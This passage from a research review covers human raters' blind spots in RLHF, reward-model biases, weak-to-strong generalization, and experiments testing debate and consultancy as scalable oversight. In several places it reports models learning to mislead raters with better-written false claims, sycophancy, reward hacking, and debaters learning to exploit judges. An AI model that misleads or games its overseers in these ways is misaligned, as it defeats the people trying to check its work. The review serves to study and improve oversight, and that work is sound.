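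The rise in false positives also still holds as a finding about readers. However the second set of arguments was produced, its false claims were better written, and people with the same passage and the same three minutes accepted 70% of wrong answers instead of 47%. It is unclear how often ordinary training produces such text, but the critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems whose developers were training on user feedback.

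### Missing the source and misunderstanding it

The dispute depends on whether judges make mistakes because they never had the source or because they had it but couldn't follow it. Error rates tend to hide this difference, since both kinds of judge may make the same number of mistakes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, separated the two causes by giving the same judge the same task with and without the source. Their judges were language models, so the results don't transfer directly to people, but all memory of the source can be removed from a language model, which is hard to arrange with a human rater.

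One of their examples is a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. The judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three separate runs when it was shown the answer alone, which reads as a careful refusal to guess. When it was also shown the passages, the judge found that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

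The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left unflagged. Chance is 50%. Three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but could not make up for the missing document, which contained the information needed to check the claims.

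The remaining fifth of the verdicts were wrong even with the document available, and these are the ones that better reading could improve. Some of these errors come from the length of the documents. On summaries of long documents, having the source raised the judge's accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, so the judge made almost no use of it. On a set of shorter question-answering items, the judge found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, and 92.7% when given the whole source. It raised somewhat more false alarms with the three sentences. As in QuALITY, most of the evidence was in a small part of the text.

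Kumar and colleagues also let AI systems revise their answers in response to the judge's complaints. This changes individual answers without training the model, but it shows the effect of advice from an uninformed judge. On a test of following detailed instructions, answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After revisions guided by a judge who saw only the answer, they met 70%. After a request to revise without any comments, they met 87%. Over three rounds, the uninformed judge's advice made the answers worse each time. The damage was nearly as great when the judge could see the user's general request but not the specific requirements, which is roughly the position of a rater who reads two responses carefully but skims the prompt.

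The harm varied with the task. On questions where the judge lacked only the background text, its advice lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, about as much as simply asking for a revision did. The researchers, who work for a company called Hosho, report that only 32 of the 81 detailed predictions they tested met the target set in advance. The main contrast between judges with and without the source does not depend on those predictions.

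The original reading experiment trained its model on a signal produced without the source text, then tested it on people who had the text but too little time. Better reading can't make up for a missing text, though more time or skill might reduce the errors people make when they have it. A developer who sees only a high error rate can't tell which problem is causing it.

### What reward models learn about length, doubt and agreement

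Few studies follow raters' mistakes all the way into a trained model. Many more examine the reward model in between. An early example, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), studied length. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, a model trained with a reward model built on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, learned to write longer answers of lower quality. A long answer looks thorough to someone who doesn't check it, so hurried raters could easily teach a model to write this way.

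Newer reward models can instead be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (170 to 185 words on average) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A good reward model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older model chose at random when the lengths were similar but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newest models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred the short wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, but overcorrected.

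All five reward models also gave a wrong answer a lower score when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. Adding the phrase to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Crowdworkers were also more forgiving of assertive text, so this bias may come from raters. The tests can't confirm that, since they examine finished reward models, and the overcorrection for length shows that developers add biases too.

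Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the same reward models and subtracted points for every 100 tokens it wrote. Its answers got shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Length, confidence and apparent quality are correlated in the data, so when a model can no longer earn reward through one, training pushes it towards the others. The researchers examined 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias instead of moving it. If raters are swayed by surface features, correcting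 for those features afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for labels from people who checked the content.

Agreement with the user is the other well-known case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues found a similar bias in existing reward models, and also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

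They suggest a way to find out how much of this bias comes from raters who don't know the answer. If raters reward agreement because they hold the same false belief, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers than when somebody else does. If raters like a supportive tone, separating the two roles should have less effect. Nobody has run this comparison yet. It is directly relevant to data such as Chatbot Arena's, where the voter is always the person who asked, and people often ask because they don't know the answer.

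Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to each feature and removing it. This did not work well for agreement. Length and hedging are simple properties of a text, whereas telling whether an answer flatters a false belief requires knowing that the belief is false.

### Models that do better than their labels

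There is good evidence that a model can be better than its raters, though the results so far might suggest otherwise. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels produced by much weaker ones. The weak models stood in for human raters and the strong models for future AI systems. The strong models were usually more accurate than the labels they learned from.

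They measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 75% has recovered half the gap. On a range of standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered about half the gap. It recovered more when the training also reinforced its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the student typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

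The strong model can do this because it already has a good deal of knowledge about the task. It mainly learns from the labels which of its abilities to use, and it needn't copy every mistake. This works best when the mistakes are random. If the mistakes behind a 41% error rate were entirely random, a developer could make up for them with about 30 times as many comparisons.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the condition precise for an idealised version of the problem in which the model predicts a number:

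student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

A student that reproduces its teacher's labels exactly never disagrees with the teacher, so it is not guaranteed to improve on them. A student improves to the extent that it cannot, or does not, imitate the teacher's mistakes. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student is capable of giving the right answer.

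Human raters' mistakes may be unusually easy to imitate. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a future model will have read a vast amount of human writing, and so may be able to predict human errors better than the strong models in their experiment predicted those of a small model. The reward-model studies add to this concern. A preference for confident or long answers depends on features so simple that a single direction inside the model captures much of them, and a student model that already has these features will easily learn the preference.

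The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues is a small example involving reading comprehension. Its model answered 72% of two-option questions correctly, while hurried raters judged questions of the same kind correctly only 59% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena voters, who had judged other material. The reward model was also a language model that could read the whole story, and its prompt told it to check whether the answer was correct, so some of the improvement probably came from its own reading. Raters who can't finish a text in three minutes don't necessarily stop a model from learning to answer questions about it, as long as the model and its reward model can read the text themselves.

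## Debates judged by people who have not read the text

If a model can read a long text and the person rating its answers can't, the developer could have models help the rater. But help from a model that may be wrong is only useful if the rater can tell when it is wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed a debate between two equally capable models, with a person as the judge. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided.

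Testing debate requires a judge who knows less than the debaters and a question whose answer the experimenter knows. Reading questions provide both easily. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) note that people cannot readily check technical writing, which takes expertise, or long writing, which takes time. They chose to test debate on long writing. The judge, an ordinary person who has barely seen the story, stands in for an overseer who knows less than the system being overseen. The stories, questions and gold labels come from the QuALITY dataset.

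Later experimenters used a hidden-text design, in which only the debaters can read the story. The stories are little-known science fiction, so judges have almost no information at the start. In one of these experiments, 91% of judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55%.

### One question about "The Cool War"

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, published transcripts of several sessions on the same question about "The Cool War", a story in which a Soviet agent called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The question is whether he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans (answer A, the gold label) or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans (answer B).

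Two people who had read the story argued in front of a judge who had not. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine.

B's debater had a strong quotation from just before the sale, when Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A's debater quoted a later scene in which the arrested Cubans say that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The judge moved to 70% for B and complained that A's evidence didn't mention arms. A's debater pointed out that it did, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% for A. A's debater then quoted the moment when Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge noticed that B's debater had not contested any of this later evidence, and finished at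 99% for A.

A different judge got the same question as a consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. This adviser argued for B. The judge was careful, insisting on highlighted quotations and asking to see the beginning and end of the story and what someone defending A would cite. The adviser admitted that the Cubans were caught with weapons, but never mentioned that they claimed to have been framed or that Pashkov left the invoice in the car. After eleven speeches, the judge chose B at 60% and remarked that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

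The researchers picked this example because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Their experiment also included AI debaters, which did worse than the human debaters on this question. Two copies of GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotation about disturbances until the judge called the debate circular and settled on A at 65%.

### Two experiments in which arguments added nothing

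Parrish and colleagues tried a much shorter format a year earlier. They paid 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY passages in full and argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who could look at the passage for 90 seconds. They worked under three conditions and never judged the same question twice. In the first they had only the passage. In the second they also had the quotations for both answers, and could click on a quotation to jump to its place in the text. In the third they also had the arguments.

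On the largest group of questions, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. Guessing would give 50%. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. These workers did no better or worse than those who had used the arguments.

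Each extra quotation supporting an answer made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose it when they also saw the arguments. Longer arguments had a similar but smaller effect, even though correct arguments were not longer than incorrect ones.

Workers had only 90 seconds for a 5,000-word passage and two arguments, but the typical worker answered after about a minute, and accuracy was much the same in the researchers' pilots with 60 to 120 seconds. A more serious weakness is that the writers never saw each other's arguments, so they could not rebut false claims.

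The same group fixed this in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which new writers attacked the existing arguments one by one. The judges were the better half of 32 freelancers. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain if they weren't sure.

The judges were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%, and the rest were abstentions. The differences were not statistically significant, and the increase in wrong answers disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction, but it would probably have detected a large benefit.

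### Hiding the story from the judge

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the passage, and they used better debaters. Their 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument. Judges could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they liked, but each round carried a small penalty in a ranking of judges.

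The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it stayed just significant after the team allowed for differences between judges. The team started collecting consultancies later, with a somewhat different mix of people. Judges did better in debates despite seeing less of the story. Debaters quoted 3.5% of it on average, against 5.8% in consultancies, and debates averaged 2.7 rounds, against 4.0.

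Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less convincing in that position, and judges were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also repeated itself and quoted little. When GPT-4 served as both debater and consultant, judges were 78% accurate after debates and 80% accurate after consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two.

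The next year, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clear result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Software checked whether each quotation matched the story. They trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who gave good explanations and agreed well with the others. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People given only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

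People who had read the whole text scored 89% on the hard half of the questions in QuALITY, so the judges came close to matching readers. The real gap between judges and readers is probably wider, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

A transcript in this experiment was at most 900 words long, which takes under four minutes to read. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters had three minutes with the entire passage on the screen and were right only about 59% of the time on questions from the same test. The model's arguments gave those raters little help, but even allowing for that, a few hundred well-chosen words seem to help a judge more than three minutes with the source.

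### Why the results changed

| Experiment | What judges had without any argument | Accuracy without arguments | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | the passage for 90 seconds, and both sides' quotations | 73% | not tested | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | the passage for up to 5 minutes, and both sides' quotations | 75% | not tested | 72% |
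| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | the question and two answers | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | the question and two answers | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The difference in the second column probably explains most of the change. In the two early experiments, judges who saw no arguments still had the passage and the best quotations each side could find. In the later ones, judges saw quotations only in the debate, so the benefit of the quotations counted towards debate's score.

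Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotations separately with an AI judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the dishonest side could then make things up more easily. It rose when they could quote but not argue. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that people gained from quotations and not from arguments. For people, though, the benefit of quotations alone remains an inference, because none of Parrish and colleagues' main experiments tested it. In a pilot for their two-turn experiment, they did show some judges only the quotations before letting them open the passage, but they used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit.

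The quotations have to come from opponents, though. Human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters together, but they had no reason to quote passages that would weaken their own case. In the drug-trial example, someone defending the smooth summary would not mention the paragraph on patients over 75, and a judge who hasn't read the report wouldn't know to ask for it, but an opponent would quote it.

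Other differences between the experiments seem to matter less. Michael and colleagues thought the judge's questions had helped, but Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well whether they could ask questions or just read a finished transcript. Longer exchanges don't seem to be the reason either, since Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Time and motivation could explain the first null result, where crowdworkers earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents if they were right. They don't explain the second well, because its judges were selected and most had time to spare within the five-minute limit.

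The skill of the debaters seems to matter. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with experienced human debaters, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' study, AI judges likewise became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, because training would make models more persuasive. But debater skill can't fully explain the null results of Parrish and colleagues, who rated a sample of their writers' arguments out of ten and found an average above seven.

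### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The experimenters make consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly half the time. Real AI assistants are usually right more often than that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) also uses consultancy as a comparison, and acknowledges that this difference probably makes it a weak one.

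The published figures allow a rough test of the objection. If an adviser is right a fraction q of the time, then

judge's accuracy = q × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

Michael and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. If consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often, the judges' overall score of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right. At those rates, judges would match the 84% they scored with debate if the consultant were right about 86% of the time, provided that they still trusted and doubted the consultant to the same degree.

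In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether short claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after they questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant.

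That small decline is the net result of two large, opposite changes. Combining the rows of their results gives a rise from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and a fall from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. A consultant who was right about 70% of the time would therefore have matched the debates.

Kenton and colleagues studied advisers who choose which answer to defend, with AI models as judges. On questions about a text hidden from the judges, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with the adviser than with a debate in which one side had made the same choice. But when that choice was wrong, judges were much better at noticing it in the debate.

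The objection therefore holds if the aim is the highest average accuracy, because people can do as well or better by listening only to an adviser who is usually right. It is weaker if the aim is to stop a model from learning to mislead, since that depends on how often wrong answers win. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants defending a wrong answer won 40% of the time, compared with 16% for debaters defending one.

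### When the judge can't follow the evidence

A genuine quotation settles a question only if the judge understands what was quoted. Suppose a debater quotes the drug trial's confidence interval to a judge who doesn't know what a confidence interval is. The judge needs an explanation, and the two debaters can offer different ones. Checking that the numbers appear in the report doesn't help the judge choose between them.

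Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with judges who could not program. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right after hearing from AI debaters or an AI consultant. They had a search engine, but on average they opened less than one website per session. Five people took part in each of two pilots. The models could not argue competently for the wrong output on easy programs, and they made too many mistakes on both sides on harder ones. Consultants fooled the judges too rarely for the experiment to represent an expert who can exploit a layperson, so the researchers abandoned it. They did not count the result as evidence against debate.

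Most of the other evidence comes from AI judges. Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and unaided answers on nine tasks, with judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. When only the debaters could read an article, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than unaided. Every judge did better still when given the article. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden but the judge knew less or reasoned less well, debate was at best a small improvement over the judge answering alone. The judges had no training in judging debates, which may have held them back.

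Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works in such cases in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it assesses whether the solution is right, and a weaker model judges. In the comparison condition, the solver defends its own answer without a critic. This avoids the objection to consultancy, because no model has to argue for an answer it was assigned. Adding the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs of models and made no difference in two others. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

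In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's comments. In the others, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its comments without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has since added mathematics problems, and describes the requirement for success as a minimum level of ability in the judge. In earlier work, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges accepted plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

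If people are similar, a layperson who can't check a critic's claims may gain little from hearing them. Rahman and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since few of their participants could have judged a study of viral aerosols unaided. But the debaters could cite scientific sources, so part of the benefit may again have come from evidence the judges lacked.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people across their experiments judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments little known to the public. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Neither side had a hidden text. Each person judged one debate and answered before and after reading it.

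Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). But the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its score by nearly nine points on average. The two groups' final scores also differ by about nine points. Someone who knew the answers to 15% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 57.6%. To reach Khan and colleagues' 88% the same way, they would have to know 76% of the answers.

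The people in this experiment had a harder starting point than QuALITY judges because, by design, about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Moving someone from a confident error to doubt is some improvement, even if they still can't tell which side is right. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The same debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Developers would need AI judges to train models on debates at scale, and Carro and colleagues' review of that work also finds mixed results. In one 2026 experiment, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with training on an AI model's ratings. In another, debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

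### Finding a passage and understanding it

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and noted the causes, often more than one per session. Converting their figures into shares of all sessions, including the ones judges got right, gives the following:

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 14% |
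| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 7% | 5% |
| Judge missed a clear argument | 6% | 5% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 5% | 6% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 4% | 2% |
| Judge misread the question | 3% | 1% |

Missing evidence was common enough to explain the whole ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. Judges made mistakes in reading and reasoning about equally often in both. No figure is based on more than 13 sessions, but the results suggest that debate helped judges by finding the right passage for them and did little to improve how well they read it.

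Judges can misread even short extracts. The judge of the debate on "The Cool War" overlooked the words "small arms" in a quotation of a few lines, and recovered only by telling the debaters what seemed to be missing. In Irving and Askell's informal test, the honest debater never found out that the judge had misunderstood the question. Asking judges to explain their thinking can reveal such mistakes. But Khan and colleagues found no overall gain from letting judges speak, so either these corrections are rare or the conversation also does some harm.

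A judge can also reach the right answer without understanding much of the story. The judge who chose A at 99% cited the fact that A's evidence came later in the plot and that B's debater had not disputed it. This is a sensible way to decide between evenly matched debaters. But it assumes the losing debater was able and motivated to rebut a flawed argument, and it would fail if neither debater had spotted the flaw.

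Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges learn anything about the subject of a debate. Some of their participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For instance, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners were in service could make a good guess. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is still unclear whether judges learned about the subject or only which of two claims to believe.

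## Trials of rater testing, pay and reading time

Debate can show a judge the right passage, but the judge still has to read it. Many developers also try to improve the reading itself by testing applicants, training raters, paying for accuracy or allowing more time. Far fewer have tested how these measures affect judgements, and most of those measured agreement between raters rather than accuracy.

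### Reading tests for applicants

Researchers commonly hire crowdworkers based on their approval rate, the share of their past work that clients have accepted. This rate is a poor guide to how well someone reads because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) note in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* that an estimated 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

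For their first debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues tested only applicants with at least that approval rate and 5,000 completed tasks. Applicants read five passages of 105 to 184 words and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Of 400 people, 249 (62%) reached the 90% pass mark. For the pilot, a different group read one 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions. The pass mark was lower, at 85%, but only 77 of 140 (55%) reached it. Pang and colleagues gave applicants for QuALITY about 3,000 words to read and included ambiguous questions to see whether applicants would notice them. Only 45 of 148 (30%) passed.

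More than a third of experienced workers with nearly perfect records therefore failed on passages that take less than a minute each to read. Some may have rushed, and a test score doesn't separate careless readers from weak ones. Neither team hired people who had failed, so the tests can't show how much screening improved the later work. The debate experiment offers some indirect evidence that screening helps. Workers who did well under one condition tended to do well under the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43, so a trial run of the real task could pick out better judges, though with many mistakes.

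Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, compared screened workers with unscreened ones. They started with 200 people on Mechanical Turk. Sixty-two failed an attention check, which told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Only 26 did well enough on three practice documents, and 12 of those finished another hour of work. The remaining workers then scored how much information pairs of summaries had in common. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 among screened workers and 0.08 among unscreened ones.

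Screening may not have improved accuracy. The screened workers' scores correlated at 0.03 with experts' scores on a sample of 50 questions, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to support any conclusion. The experts' alpha, a measure of their agreement with each other, was 0.52. This was no higher than the screened workers' alpha, so no one could have told from agreement which group to trust. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts', with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

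### What developers screened for

Meta directly tested the reading comprehension of people applying to work on its data. *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on one of the company's model families, lists four tests for applicants. One took 50 minutes and had timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Another had 42 questions, and applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the other two, they had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions about response quality, and write at least six responses. The paper gives the pass marks but does not compare the people who passed with anyone else.

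OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, largely by how often they agreed with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They described their aim as aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This kind of screening would remove some people who misread responses, but also people who understand every response and value brevity more than the researchers do.

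Stiennon and colleagues, who supervised their raters closely, also measured agreement. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports that the researchers on that project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached 95% when people discussed the comparisons. The rise could have come from correcting misreadings or from people giving way to confident colleagues.

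Outsiders know little about what developers do now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies gave limited detail on how they selected and trained raters, and they disclosed less about human feedback in recent documents than in earlier ones.

Academic practice is easier to examine. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer AI-written texts. Only 22% described any quality control for the judgements, and 6% mentioned filtering the data, for example with attention checks. These papers mostly evaluated models rather than training them, and researchers may run checks they don't report. Some recent teams do screen raters heavily. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 Prolific workers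 took a qualifying task and about 50 went on to the main task.

### Teachers, crowdworkers and short training

Hiring people with relevant experience is an alternative to screening crowdworkers. Karpinska and colleagues compared crowdworkers with three English teachers. Both groups rated 400 stories, all under about 150 words, on a scale from 1 to 5. People wrote 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model, generated the other 200. GPT-2's stories often strayed from their prompts, so a careful reader should have scored them lower for relevance.

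| Raters | Relevance of human stories | Relevance of GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Crowdworkers shown one kind of story | 3.46 to 3.71, depending on the day | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers shown both side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 |

The last row suggests that the crowdworkers could see much of the difference but had no stable scale for rating it. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Some of the teachers' advantage therefore came from practice at the task. The result also favours preference comparisons, which always show raters two texts, over scores for single responses.

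Teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human-written story and 87 on one by GPT-2, while crowdworkers averaged 135 and 92. But about 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds, which is roughly the time it takes to read 150 words once and leaves none for scoring. The platform's records did not show this, because workers accept several tasks at once and leave them open. One worker had a recorded average of 360 seconds, but the median gap between their submissions was 13 seconds.

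Removing the quick workers from one day's ratings of human stories raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but hardly changed the relevance score. The teachers made mistakes too. When two of them re-rated the stories they had disagreed about most, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating in about 20% of cases. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked general knowledge that a story relied on.

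Short training did less than practice. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3. Untrained workers were right 49.9% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers then tried three kinds of training on new workers:

| Training | Accuracy | Pay for five texts |
|---|---|---|
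| None | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% | $1.25 |
| Three practice texts with explanations | 55% | $1.75 |
| Three practice pairs with explanations | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and only when the three kinds of writing were combined. The practice texts also changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about spelling, grammar and style fell from 47% to 33%. Raters can evidently learn to pay more attention to content without becoming much better at judging it. Agreement was again a poor guide to accuracy, since the workers who agreed most, those judging stories after reading the written advice, were right half the time.

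Someone may understand every sentence of a recipe without being able to tell whether a machine wrote it, so the experiment is only weak evidence about training people to check facts. The more recent hotel experiment by Schmidtová and colleagues is closer to checking facts, and its crowdworkers often marked correct passages as errors despite their instructions.

### Clearer instructions

For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge AI responses to questions about images. In pilot rounds, the experts disagreed about small points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions, asking the experts to focus on major errors and to count major omissions as well. The share of responses that all three experts judged the same way, as correct or incorrect, rose from 61% to 75%.

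If each expert is right with probability a, independently of the others, all three agree with probability a³ + (1 − a)³. The rise in agreement would then mean that accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%. But the experts could also have agreed more without reading any better, because the new instructions told them to ignore the points they had been arguing about. Asking for omissions is more likely to have improved their reading, since people rarely notice what a text leaves out unless they look for it. The researchers made both changes at once and measured only agreement.

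These experts also checked the reasoning in responses that had reached the right answer to college-level and mathematics questions. The researchers discarded 40% of these responses because the experts found flaws. Specialists can evidently judge reasoning separately from the final answer when explicitly asked to, but without a separate gold label for the reasoning, it is impossible to tell how many flaws they missed or wrongly reported.

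### Why an extra minute doesn't help and an hour does

The evidence on reading time seems contradictory. In their pilots, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds with a QuALITY story, and the limit made almost no difference to accuracy. In the main experiment, where everyone had 90 seconds, judges who spent longer were no more accurate. Yet people answering the same kind of question were right 91% of the time after reading the whole text and 48% of the time when given 45 seconds with it.

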